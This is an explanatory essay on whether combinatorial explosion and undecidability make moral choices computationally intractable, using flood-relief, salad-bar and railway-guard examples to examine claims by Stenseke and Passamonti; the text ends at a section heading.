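# Combinatorial explosion in moral choice: does the number of options make moral questions intractable?

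## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

Combinatorial explosion occurs when the number of combinations grows so fast that adding a few items makes it infeasible to check every combination. Someone deciding whether to do each of ten things this weekend has 1,024 possible combinations. With twenty things the number passes a million, and with thirty it passes a billion. Computer scientists encounter this problem in puzzles, board games and timetables, and some writers have applied it to ethics. They suggest that because people and machines facing a moral choice can also combine their possible actions, neither may ever be able to work out what morality requires of them.

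An option is something an agent (a person or machine that acts) could do at a given time, either on its own or as part of a plan. A plan is a set or sequence of actions that the agent judges as a whole. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it permissible to break this promise?", a decision problem. An open-ended question, such as "What should I do about this promise?", has an act or a plan as its answer. They call this a search problem, or an optimization problem if the answer must be the best one.

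### Two statements of the claim

The fullest statement of the claim is *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023), a long preprint that a journal published in 2024. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, writes problems from moral theories as tasks with defined inputs and outputs, then works out how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Most of the problems turn out to be computationally difficult, and Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Stenseke lists eight sources of difficulty, and combinations of actions are only one of them. Others include predicting effects from uncertain causes, dealing with other agents with their own plans, and learning from examples.

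The problems come from three families of moral theory. Under consequentialism, what matters is how things turn out, so the agent has to find the act or plan with the best outcome. Under deontology, some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome, so the agent has to check whether an act complies with them. Virtue ethics starts from good character, so the agent has to learn to act as a person of good character would.

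Massimo Passamonti, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, makes a shorter and broader version of the claim in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024). Passamonti separates yes-or-no questions from open-ended ones and writes that both "imply the existence of infinite combinations of ethical choices". Passamonti credits Stenseke with showing from these combinations that moral problems are intractable, and claims to reach the same conclusion more simply, from a limit on computers that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

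Stenseke counts a finite number of options, so "infinite" is too strong. If each of *n* actions can be done at most once, then ignoring order there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, which is an enormous number when *n* is large. Getting infinitely many options requires something more, such as an action that the agent may repeat without limit, or an amount to choose, like how much money to give. The two authors also reach different conclusions, though both use the word "intractable".

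### Three things the claim could mean

On the weakest reading, the claim is that there are too many options to list. This is often true, but it doesn't show that the best option is hard to find. If a weekly shop has thirty items and each comes in two brands, there are more than a billion possible baskets. Nobody could write them all down, but anyone can find the cheapest by comparing thirty pairs of price tags. This short cut works because the prices add up. It fails when there are interactions, meaning cases where two things together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, such as a discount for buying a particular coffee with a particular milk. So we can conclude very little from the number of options until we also know how their values are related.

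A stronger reading is that every possible method of finding the best option, including those nobody has thought of yet, takes too many steps. To show that a problem is intractable in this sense, one has to argue that no method is much better than exhaustive search, which means checking every possible plan and keeping the best, at least for the hardest cases. Most of Stenseke's results are of this kind. Showing that exhaustive search would take forever is not enough, because that is also true of the shopping basket problem, which is tractable.

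The strongest reading is that no algorithm exists, however long the agent is willing to wait. An algorithm is a procedure that someone could follow mechanically, step by step. Combinatorial explosion alone cannot support this reading. If the list of plans is finite and the agent can work out the value of each one, exhaustive search will eventually finish. Conversely, there may be no algorithm even for a question with only two possible answers, and Turing's result, on which Passamonti relies, is about such a question. The essay therefore introduces the subject with a remark about the number of options, then uses a word that means "too many steps" for the conclusion that no algorithm exists.

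### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists count the steps a method takes instead of the seconds, because seconds depend on the machine. They then ask how fast that count grows as the problem gets larger. If every guest at a party shakes hands with every other, ten guests make 45 handshakes and a hundred make 4,950. This growth is polynomial, because the number of handshakes stays below a fixed power of the number of guests, in this case the square. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomially many steps, whatever the power. This convention is rough, since a problem of size *n* whose fastest method took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would count as tractable even though the method would be too slow to use.

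Stenseke illustrates exponential growth with a salad bar. Each ingredient is either in or out, so every new ingredient doubles the number of possible salads. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, and a person who could imagine one a second would need about 34 years to get through them. At a billion salads a second, fifty ingredients would take 13 days. The preprint gives 37 billion years for sixty ingredients, but the correct figure is about 37 years. Reaching 37 billion years would take only about thirty more ingredients. Similarly, a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more ingredients in the same time.

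This is also why results about computers might apply to people. Stenseke appeals to the invariance thesis, the widely accepted view that any two reasonable kinds of computing device, including neural networks, differ in speed by at most a polynomial amount. If so, a problem that is intractable for a laptop is also intractable for a brain.

Step counts usually refer to the worst case, the input of a given size that takes a method the most steps. A person trying twenty keys in a lock may find the right one first, but the worst case is twenty tries. Intractability is a claim about worst cases, so a problem can be intractable even if most of the inputs people meet are easy.

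The classes themselves are groups of problems sorted by difficulty. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. "Is anyone on this guest list allergic to nuts?" belongs there, because one pass down the list answers it. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a person who has the right evidence in hand can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. Sudoku is the usual illustration, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use it: filling in the grid can be painful, while checking a finished grid takes seconds. (Strictly, the class concerns grids of any size, since a grid of fixed size has only finitely many cases.)

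An agent might be able to check quickly that a plan is good without being able to confirm that no other plan is better. Suppose a cook asks whether any possible salad scores at least nine out of ten. Tasting one that does is enough to show that the answer is yes. If the cook then asks whether that salad is the best one possible, tasting it can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on all the other salads.

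A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving every problem in NP. NP-hard problems can be open-ended questions as well as yes-or-no ones. One example is packing a suitcase when each item has a weight and a usefulness, and the traveller wants the most useful load under the airline's weight limit.

PSPACE contains all of NP. It covers yes-or-no problems that a method can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a car at the back of a crowded car park can get out when vehicles can only roll forwards and backwards. In a big enough car park, the shortest way out may take exponentially many moves, so even a correct list of moves could be too long to check. But a solver needs little memory, because the positions of the cars at any moment take little space to record. Planning problems are often of this kind,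 because each step changes which steps are possible next.

Undecidable problems are harder than all of these. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish, as a user might want to know when a program shows a spinning wheel. Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. Waiting can confirm that a program stops, but not that it never will. Still, the proof doesn't rule out understanding particular programs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the theory of computation blog Computational Complexity, that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were meant to work.

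### Whether the hard problems are really hard

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. That would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P. The question has been open for 55 years and was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin reported speculation that AI companies might settle it soon. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture. Scott Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation, put its probability at 96 per cent in a post of 24 November, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about calculations built from addition and multiplication.

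Aaronson's figure was 97 per cent before the autumn, and the reason it dropped affects how the moral claim should be stated. Researchers had long assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. According to this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem of finding out whether a long list of conditions, each of the form "this, or that, or the other", can all hold together. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm that does slightly better, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time. It is therefore safe to say that NP-hard problems probably need more than polynomial time, but no longer that they need exponential time.

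The new algorithm changes nothing for anyone with an actual decision to make. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it remains a plain exhaustive search on every input that would fit in the memory of any computer. A proof that P = NP could be equally useless in practice, because the method it promised might count as fast only in the technical sense that its running time is polynomial, and *n*¹⁰⁰ is polynomial too.

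### What an NP-hardness result leaves open

A well-known cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling the boss that he can't find a fast method for a problem, but neither can a crowd of famous computer scientists. Students took this to mean that they should give up on such problems. Fortnow thinks this lesson is out of date. In the 2025 post he describes good tools that solve, or nearly solve, many practical cases of NP-complete problems (those that are both NP-hard and in NP), including the travelling salesman's search for the shortest round trip. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he goes further and says that, apart from codebreaking, there are fewer and fewer examples of real problems that still need P = NP.

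Small inputs are easy to solve even when the problem is hard in general. With eight items, there are 256 ways to pack the suitcase, and a patient traveller can go through them in an evening.

With fifty items, there are about a quadrillion ways to pack. Suppose, though, that every item weighs a whole number of kilograms and the limit is twenty. The traveller can then consider the items one at a time, recording after each one the most useful load found so far at each weight from zero to twenty. This takes about a thousand entries, and the best load is among the entries for the last item. The whole-number weights and low limit give the problem a special structure that removes the explosion. If the weights were in fractions of a milligram, the same method would need far too many entries to be practical.

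The traveller can also settle for less than the best load. Some methods for packing the suitcase get within one per cent of the best in polynomial time, or within a tenth of one per cent with somewhat more computation. These methods have an approximation guarantee, a proof that the answer is always within a stated distance of the best. Heuristics, short cuts that usually give a good answer without checking every option, often have no such guarantee.

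For some problems, an agent can get as close to the best solution as it likes, but for others there is a limit to how close it can get. For example, a host may want to split quarrelsome guests between two rooms so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent of the number that the best split would. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large group of optimization problems, including this one, achieving even a slightly better guarantee than the standard technique gives is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) covers the proof and its consequences.

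How much this matters morally depends on what the missing 12 per cent consists of. A host can accept a few feuding pairs in the same room. If patients or promises were at stake instead, someone would have to argue on ethical grounds that the shortfall is acceptable, because the theory of computation supplies only the percentage. Stenseke allows for this to some extent, writing in the preprint that the difficulties arise "especially if the prescriptive ideal should be optimally satisfied". A moral theory that requires less than the optimum may face an easier problem, or a different one that is just as hard.

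There is also reason to be cautious about the successes Fortnow describes, because they involve problems that somebody has already written down, with the items listed and a number attached to each. An agent facing a moral choice may have neither the list nor the numbers, and may not know whether its case is one of the easy ones.

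## Choosing the best combination from a list of actions

Stenseke's treatment of consequentialism starts with the best case for an agent, in which it already has the list of actions and the numbers for their value. The numbers come from an oracle, an imaginary device that takes any act or plan and returns a number for how good the outcome would be. The rule behind these numbers is the value function, and each question to the oracle counts as one look-up. The oracle's number already accounts for what would happen and for how much, say, a broken promise matters against a saved life, so any difficulty that remains for the agent comes from combining actions.

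### From one action to any number of them

In the simplest problem, which Stenseke labels C1, the agent can choose only one action from a list of *n*. It looks up the value of each action and remembers the best so far, which takes *n* look-ups. Including the bookkeeping, the method takes 3 + 5*n* steps, or 503 for a hundred actions. In C2, each action has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust. If these simply add up, the agent looks up every value of every action, so a hundred actions with five values each require 500 look-ups.

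C3 allows plans of one or two actions. A list of *n* actions has *n* single actions and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 plans, or 10 for a list of four and 5,050 for a list of a hundred. Order may matter, since announcing a shelter on the radio before someone unlocks it differs from announcing it afterwards. Each pair then counts twice, and the total is *n*². (The article gives *n*(*n* − 1), which leaves out the single actions.) In both cases the number of plans grows only quadratically, so the problem is tractable.

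C4 removes the limit of two, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans if order is ignored. If order counts, a plan can start with any of the *n* actions, then either stop or continue with any ordered plan made from the other *n* − 1. One action gives one plan, so two give 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, three give 3 × (4 + 1) = 15, and four give 4 × (15 + 1) = 64. Entry *A007526* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same rule and traces the count back to a book of 1659. It also gives a direct formula, which is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*) times *e* (about 2.718), minus one, rounded down.

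| Actions on the list | One action (C1) | Up to two (C3) | Any set (C4) | Any ordered set (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Stenseke's salad bar example is the same problem as C4, with ingredients in place of actions. The journal version still gives the time for sixty ingredients as 37 billion years, when it should be about 37 years.

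The jump from C3 to C4 comes from removing the limit on how many actions a plan may contain, but real agents often have such a limit. A person with one free evening can do perhaps five things, however many good causes there are. Twenty actions make 21,699 plans of up to five actions, compared with more than a million if there is no limit. A hundred actions make about 79 million plans of up to five, which a computer could check but a person could not. Without the limit, a hundred actions make too many plans for either to check.

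### A flood-relief example

Suppose a town council can take four actions on the night of a flood. Opening a shelter is worth 5 on its own. Sending the council's only van with medicine is worth 4, and sending it with blankets is worth 3. A radio notice telling people to leave home is worth −1, because without a shelter they would have nowhere to go. Two pairs of actions interact. Making both van trips subtracts 10 from their combined value, because the van would still be out when the bridge closes. Opening the shelter and broadcasting the notice adds 6 to their combined value, because the notice fills the shelter.

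Ignoring order, these are the fifteen plans:

| Plan | Value | Plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 5 | Medicine, notice | 3 |
| Medicine | 4 | Blankets, notice | 2 |
| Blankets | 3 | Shelter, medicine, blankets | 2 |
| Notice | −1 | Shelter, medicine, notice | 14 |
| Shelter, medicine | 9 | Shelter, blankets, notice | 13 |
| Shelter, blankets | 8 | Medicine, blankets, notice | −4 |
| Shelter, notice | 10 | All four | 7 |
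| Medicine, blankets | −3 | | |

A council that judged each action by itself would do the three that are good on their own and leave out the notice. That plan scores 2, less than any one of the three would score alone. The best plan scores 14 and includes the notice, the only action that is harmful by itself. Stenseke's salad bar example shows the same problem. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 separately but −10 together, and a customer who takes every tasty ingredient gets both.

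But if the council knows which actions interact, it needs only six look-ups instead of fifteen. The van trips affect only each other, and so do the shelter and the notice, so the council can settle each pair separately, with three look-ups for each. Medicine alone is the best use of the van, worth 4, and the shelter and the notice together are worth 10, for a total of 14. Thirty actions that interacted only in fifteen separate pairs would need 45 look-ups instead of about a billion.

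### What the agent knows about the values

The difficulty of C4 therefore depends on what the agent knows about the value function before it starts. If it knows that the values of actions add up, the problem is as easy as C1, because the agent can look at each action once and keep only those with a positive value.

Few people's preferences are that simple. Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005), in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, ask which models of human choice a brain could carry out, and use pizza toppings to show where adding up values fails. An imaginary customer likes pepperoni more than pineapple, and salami more than ham, but prefers ham with pineapple to pepperoni with salami. Adding up a value for each topping can't produce that ordering, because the two better toppings would always have the higher total. Fishburn and LaValle (1996), in *Binary interactions and subset choice*,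 had warned that analysts often add up the values of separate items and so risk choosing something well short of the best.

At the other extreme, any plan may have any value, and knowing the values of some plans tells the agent nothing about the rest. The agent then has to check every plan to be sure of finding the best. Suppose it has checked all but one and found that each is worth 0. The last plan might be worth 1 or −1, so an agent that stops there can't know whether it has missed the best. (If the scale has a maximum, as Stenseke's taste scale does at 10, a lucky agent may find a plan with that value and stop early, but the worst case stays the same.) This proof doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. Even if P = NP, the agent would need just as many look-ups, because a faster way to calculate wouldn't give it the missing values. Settling for a nearly best plan doesn't help either, since the unchecked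 plan might be worth a million.

Whether a moral problem counts as intractable can depend on how the values are written down, so a claim of intractability means little without that information. Suppose the agent has no oracle but gets a printed table that lists the value of each plan on its own line. It can find the best plan by reading the table once, so the number of steps is proportional to the size of the input, and the problem is tractable by the official definition. But with thirty actions the table has more than a billion lines, so the agent is no better off than it was with the oracle.

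It is also hard to believe that moral values are so disorderly. If it is good for the council to open a shelter and send medicine, it is presumably about as good to do both and lend someone a pencil. Someone who thought that lending the pencil might make the plan catastrophic, for no relevant reason, could not apply anything learned from one moral case to another. The proof that every plan needs checking is correct, but it applies to a kind of value function that is consistent with few moral theories.

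### Values that come from a short formula

In a more realistic model, suggested by the flood example, each action has its own value, each pair of actions may add a bonus or a penalty, and the value of a plan is the total. Thirty actions require at most 465 numbers, 30 for the individual actions and 435 for the pairs. The agent has all the information it needs from the start, so any remaining difficulty in finding the best plan must come from the calculation.

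The problem is still hard in general. Fishburn and LaValle sketched a proof that it is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues give a short proof that also establishes more. Both proofs start from Independent Set, a known NP-complete problem. In a flood-relief version of Independent Set, a council has a list of jobs, some pairs of which need the same boat at the same time, and asks whether it can do *k* of them without a clash.

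This becomes a planning problem if each job adds 1 point to a plan's score and each clash subtracts 1. If there are *k* jobs without a clash, doing them scores *k*. Conversely, any plan that scores at least *k* can be turned into a plan with at least *k* jobs and no clashes. Dropping one job from a clashing pair loses one point for the job and regains at least one for the clash, so the score doesn't fall. Repeating this until no clashes remain leaves a plan whose score is its number of jobs, which is still at least *k*. So the best plan scores at least *k* exactly when the council can do *k* jobs without a clash. A fast method for finding best plans would therefore solve Independent Set quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

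The proof uses only the values 1 and −1. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that the problem is therefore hard even for people who can tell only "good" from "bad" and "clash" from "no clash". With no restriction on the values, the problem is at least as hard, and *Computational Complexity of Quadratic Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (2021) ranks it as equally hard as the travelling salesman's problem.

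The problem becomes easy when no actions clash. Suppose that each action on its own lowers the total value, and that actions can only help each other, as the notice helped the shelter. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the best plan is then easy to find if every loss from an action and every bonus from a pair is 1, but they leave other values open. Operations researchers have known since the 1970s how to handle any such losses and bonuses. They convert the problem into splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight, which takes polynomial time. So the difficulty comes from actions that interfere with each other, at least when the agent may choose any number of actions.

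If the council must choose exactly *k* jobs, the problem becomes NP-hard even when every cost and bonus is 1, because it then includes the problem of finding *k* people who all get on with one another, which computer scientists call Clique. An agent who can choose any number of actions can take a whole cluster of mutually helpful ones, but an agent who must choose exactly *k* has to find the right *k* among them. A small fixed limit, like the five things a person can do in an evening, keeps the number of plans manageable, but a limit that grows with the list can make an easy problem hard.

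Some cases of these hard problems may be manageable even when the list is long. For the jobs that compete for boats, van Rooij and colleagues describe a method whose running time explodes with how much a plan must improve on doing everything at once, but not with the length of the list. To show the difference this can make, they assume each mental operation takes a tenth of a second. A search whose steps double with every item would take 3.4 years for thirty items and 4 × 10²¹ years for a hundred. If the steps instead double with each unit of some other feature of the problem, and grow only in proportion to the length of the list, a hundred items would take 43 minutes when that feature stays at 8.

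### Whether the salad bar is a subset-sum problem

Stenseke explains the difficulty differently, saying that the salad problem is NP-hard because it is an optimization version of subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. With the list 3, 5 and 6, for example, the answer is yes for a target of 8 (3 + 5) and no for a target of 10.

The salad problem resembles subset sum only superficially. Both involve choosing items from a list, but so does finding a cheap shopping basket, which is easy. In subset sum the numbers simply add up, whereas the salad problem is interesting only because taste values don't. To show that choosing a salad is NP-hard, one has to translate every subset-sum problem into a salad problem, so that anyone who could find the best salad could also solve the original problem. The article doesn't give such a translation.

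Subset sum can be encoded in a scoring rule that uses only values for single numbers and penalties for pairs. For a target *T*, each number *a* on the list gets a value of *a*(2*T* − *a*), and each pair *a* and *b* gets a penalty of 2*ab*. With a target of 8, the numbers 3, 5 and 6 get values of 39, 55 and 60. The pair 3 and 5 has a penalty of 30, so together they score 39 + 55 − 30 = 64. The pair 3 and 6 scores 63, the pair 5 and 6 scores 55, and all three together score 28. Each score is 64 minus the square of the distance between the set's sum and the target, so a set scores 64 only if its numbers add up to exactly 8. Any method that can find the best-scoring set can therefore solve subset sum.

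Researchers use the same device in practice. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) applies it to number partitioning, the task of splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. This amounts to subset sum with half the overall total as the target. *Five Starter Problems* (2024) writes out the same kind of formula to run on quantum computers.

So Stenseke's conclusion can still be proved, but subset sum is a weak basis for the proof. Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, because it can be solved by the same method used to pack a suitcase with whole-kilogram items. It is hard only when the numbers have very many digits. A proof that relies on it therefore leaves open whether choosing a salad is easy when tastes run from −10 to 10, as they do at Stenseke's salad bar. The proof from Independent Set covers this case because it uses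 no number larger than 1. If every salad may have any value, which is how Stenseke defines the problem, the argument doesn't need NP-hardness, since the customer has to try every salad anyway.

### When benefits only shrink

Instead of taking every action that is good alone, the agent can use a more careful short cut, which computer scientists call a greedy method. The agent starts with nothing, adds whichever action raises the total most, and repeats this until it reaches its limit or nothing helps. In the flood example, this method finds the best plan. It picks the shelter first (for a total of 5), then the notice (10), then the medicine (14), and stops because the blankets would lower the total to 7.

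That was luck. Suppose the shelter alone were worth −1, because staff would sit in an empty hall, while the shelter and the notice together were still worth 10. The greedy council would send the medicine for 4 points and then stop, since neither the shelter nor the notice would help by itself. It would miss the plan worth 14. Considering actions in pairs would let the council find that plan, but this method fails in other cases. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a shopper choosing among a computer, a monitor and a keyboard, which are useful only if the shopper has all three.

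The greedy method has a guarantee if three conditions hold. An action must never make things worse, doing nothing must count as 0, and an action's added benefit must never grow as the plan gets longer. Value functions that meet the last condition are called submodular. For example, a second shelter in the same street helps less than it would have without the first. The flood example breaks two conditions, because the blankets can do harm and the shelter makes the notice more useful.

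Where the conditions hold and the agent may choose up to *k* actions, the greedy plan achieves at least 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)ᵏ of the best plan's value. That is 75 per cent for two actions, about 70 per cent for three and 65 per cent for ten, and never falls below about 63 per cent. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse a version that tries every opening action and continues greedily from each. For three actions, this raises the guarantee to 83 per cent but takes about *n* times as many computations. They prove that no method with the same limit on computations can guarantee more.

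A council that chooses greedily and has money for two shelters can come close to the 75 per cent floor. Suppose a site in the north of a valley would serve 40 families and a site in the south would serve 40 others. A site in the middle would serve 20 of the northern families, 20 of the southern ones and one other family. The council builds in the middle first because that site serves the most families, 41, and then adds either of the other sites, which serves another 20. It shelters 61 families, or 76 per cent of the 80 it could have sheltered by building in the north and the south.

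Checking every pair of sites would have avoided this, and would have been quick for two shelters. The guarantee is more useful for a council with a hundred possible sites and money for twenty shelters, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the sites, while the greedy method needs fewer than two thousand look-ups.

### Plans that depend on what happens

The plans discussed so far are fixed sets or sequences of actions. People usually make conditional plans, such as to evacuate if the water is still rising at six o'clock and otherwise to wait. There are far more possible plans of this kind than fixed ones.

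Suppose the council acts four times during the night, each time choosing to wait, warn people or evacuate them. Between actions it reads the river gauge, which shows the water either rising or falling. If it ignored the gauge, it would have 3⁴ = 81 possible schedules. A plan that uses the gauge needs one choice for the first action, two for the second (one for each possible reading), four for the third and eight for the fourth. That makes 15 choices among three actions, and so 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 plans. A fifth action would bring the number of choices to 31 and the number of plans to about 618 trillion.

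Even so, the council can find the best plan without considering all 14 million. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) breaks such plans down into histories, which are records of what the agent did and observed up to a certain point. Here there are 3 histories with one action, 18 with two, 108 with three and 648 with four, or 777 in all. The council can start with the last action and pick the best of the three available in each of the 216 situations it might then face. Knowing how each of those situations will end, it chooses in the same way in the 36 situations before them, then in the six before those, and finally at the start. This takes 259 choices, each among three actions.

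This works for the same reason that the cheap shopping basket was easy to find. What the council would do if the water rose has no effect on how well things would go if the water fell, so the council can decide what to do in each case separately and combine the results, weighted by how likely each case is. The number of histories still grows about sixfold with each further action, but at ten actions there are only 36 million histories, while the number of plans has 489 digits.

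An agent can also discard inferior plans as it goes. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a method that builds long plans out of shorter ones and drops any short plan that is never better than all the others, whatever the agent believes about the state of the world. There are 2,187 plans that are three actions long. If only five were worth keeping, the agent would have 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 candidates that are four actions long, instead of 14 million. More than five may be worth keeping, but the paper reports that it seems rare for every plan to be.

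The difficulty returns when two agents must act together but cannot talk. What one rescuer should do after hearing a noise depends on what the other is doing, and the other may have heard something different. The branches of a plan now affect one another, so neither rescuer can settle them one at a time. No polynomial-time method can exist for finding the best joint plan for two or more agents, whether or not P = NP. Small cases can still be solved, as Aras and colleagues showed on a standard puzzle in which two agents listen at a pair of doors to find out which one hides a tiger. Each agent has three actions and two possible observations, which gives about 206 trillion pairs of plans over four steps. Their method found the best pair in 72 seconds, while the only earlier method able to solve the puzzle had needed several hours.

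## Asking whether one action is permissible

Passamonti argues that a computer might never work out whether a single action is permissible, even though the question has only two possible answers and looks far easier than finding the best of a billion plans. Passamonti concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from examples can't reason morally as people do.

### The drone that must strike or abort

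Passamonti begins by rewriting moral problems as questions that a computer could take as input. A yes-or-no question becomes "Does act *x* have moral property *P*, consistently with prior commitments?" Here *P* might be "permissible" or "cruel", and the commitments are whatever the answer must not contradict. The formula can produce an unlimited number of questions because there is no limit to the acts and properties that could go into it.

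Passamonti next reasons that, because no algorithm solves the halting problem, a machine working on a moral question may run forever. The example is a military drone that must either strike or abort, and might never reach a decision. Passamonti adds that such a machine is even less able to answer open-ended questions.

The number of possible questions doesn't show how hard any of them is. "Is this number even?" can be asked of infinitely many numbers, and a child can answer it for any of them by looking at the last digit. Having infinitely many options needn't make a choice hard either. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, imagines winning a million dollars for thinking of any number greater than ten. If there is no limit to the numbers a person can think of, infinitely many options win the prize, but the person can just think of eleven.

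An undecidable problem must contain infinitely many questions, because a list of correct answers to finitely many questions would count as an algorithm, even if nobody yet knew what to write on it. But telling even numbers from odd ones involves infinitely many questions too, and a single method answers them all. Passamonti therefore also needs a reason to think that no single method answers all the moral questions.

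The drone has only two options, so combinatorial explosion doesn't prevent it from choosing. The halting problem doesn't prevent it either. Suppose someone had a perfect tester, which could correctly predict whether any program would stop. Someone else could then write a program that runs the tester on itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the tester predicts that it will stop and stopping if the tester predicts that it won't. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no perfect tester can exist. But many programs are still certain to stop, such as one that checks whether a number is even. The drone's designers need only one program, and they can choose one that stops, so they don't need a tester that works on every program.

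Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain how to build machines that always stop. The most common neural networks do so because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A language model could in principle produce words forever, because it finishes only when it produces an end marker, so its operators cut it off after a set number of steps. If someone runs the model in a loop, where it plans, acts and plans again, it is no longer guaranteed to stop, but a limit on the total number of steps in the loop restores the guarantee. The drone could have a rule that it aborts unless it has calculated within thirty seconds that it should strike.

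A timer doesn't make the drone's answers correct. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list three ways in which a program that tries to solve the halting problem can fail: it can wrongly answer yes, wrongly answer no, or never answer. A timer prevents only the third. If the question of whether to strike really were undecidable, a drone that aborted by default would still make a choice, but it would sometimes abort when it should have struck, which may be a serious fault.

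Melo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest running a second program that judges each output before the machine acts on it and replaces any bad output with a safe default. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which for the drone means working out when a strike is permissible. They also suggest taking a machine that always stops and testing it on every possible input. This would settle whether it ever misbehaves, but the number of inputs explodes. If the drone's camera took pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures to check.

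It is also unclear why the halting problem should count against machines but not against people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from current physics that an ordinary computer, given enough time, could compute anything that a physical process can. As far as anyone knows, quantum theory governs every physical process. A quantum computer could therefore simulate any of them, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If this is right and brains are physical, people can't solve the halting problem either. They still make moral decisions, often by running out of time and acting by default.

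### A choice between two options that no algorithm always gets right

Englert and colleagues describe a choice between two options that is undecidable. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has repented, has written the software that controls a railway switch, and she hands over all the code. A robot guard must let her go if the software will never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must keep her in custody if any signal would make it do so. One choice is clearly right, the guard has all the information, and nothing depends on chance. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software she might have written.

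This remains true even if she guarantees that the software responds quickly to every signal. Suppose that, on receiving a signal *n* characters long, the software runs some other program for *n* steps and diverts the trolley only if that program has stopped by then. The software always responds quickly, but it is safe only if the other program never stops, so a guard that could always recognise safe software could also solve the halting problem.

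The drone example has no translation of this kind. To prove that the choice between striking and aborting is undecidable, Passamonti would have to show how to describe, for any program, a battlefield where striking is right only if that program stops. Such a battlefield is hard to imagine unless the enemy's weapons run on software that the drone has to judge. Englert and colleagues call their own situation artificial and say its purpose is to refute sweeping claims about moral machines.

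Even in the railway case, the guard can test the software on one signal after another, and if the software is dangerous, it will eventually find a signal that shows this. A guard that held the engineer during testing would never release a guilty one, but might hold an innocent one forever. Outside the story, a third option is to let the engineer go and refuse to install any software without a proof of safety. She could then write something simpler. Melo and colleagues recommend this approach for AI systems in general. No method can test every possible machine, but builders can start from parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep them safe.

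Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to other questions about programs. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property that depends on what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property. Melo and colleagues conclude that no method can tell, for every AI system, whether it always behaves as it should. Fox partly disagrees, arguing that the theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral. But even if Melo and colleagues are right, "Is this machine moral?" is a different question from "Is this act permissible?", and most people never have to answer the first question for every possible machine.

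### Why the open-ended question can be easier

The railway example also shows why the *a fortiori* step fails. If the guard had to name some software that would be safe to install, it could choose a program that keeps the switch set to the empty track whatever signal arrives. The open-ended question "Which software would be safe?" is therefore trivial, although no algorithm can answer "Is this software safe?" in every case. Similarly, a person who wants to do something permissible this afternoon can return a borrowed book without first deciding whether lying to the neighbours would be permissible.

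In another of Portmore's examples, God will grant a person and their loved ones as many days in heaven as the number the person thinks of. If there is no largest number the person can think of, every choice is worse than another that would have been just as easy, and Portmore concludes that every option is impermissible. In that case, the question of whether the person may choose a particular number is easy to answer, because the answer is always no, but the open-ended question of which number they should choose has no answer.

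The *a fortiori* step does work if the open-ended question is a request for a list of every permissible act, because anyone with that list could check whether the act in question is on it. But few people who ask what they should do want such a list.

### Finding the best plan with forty yes-or-no questions

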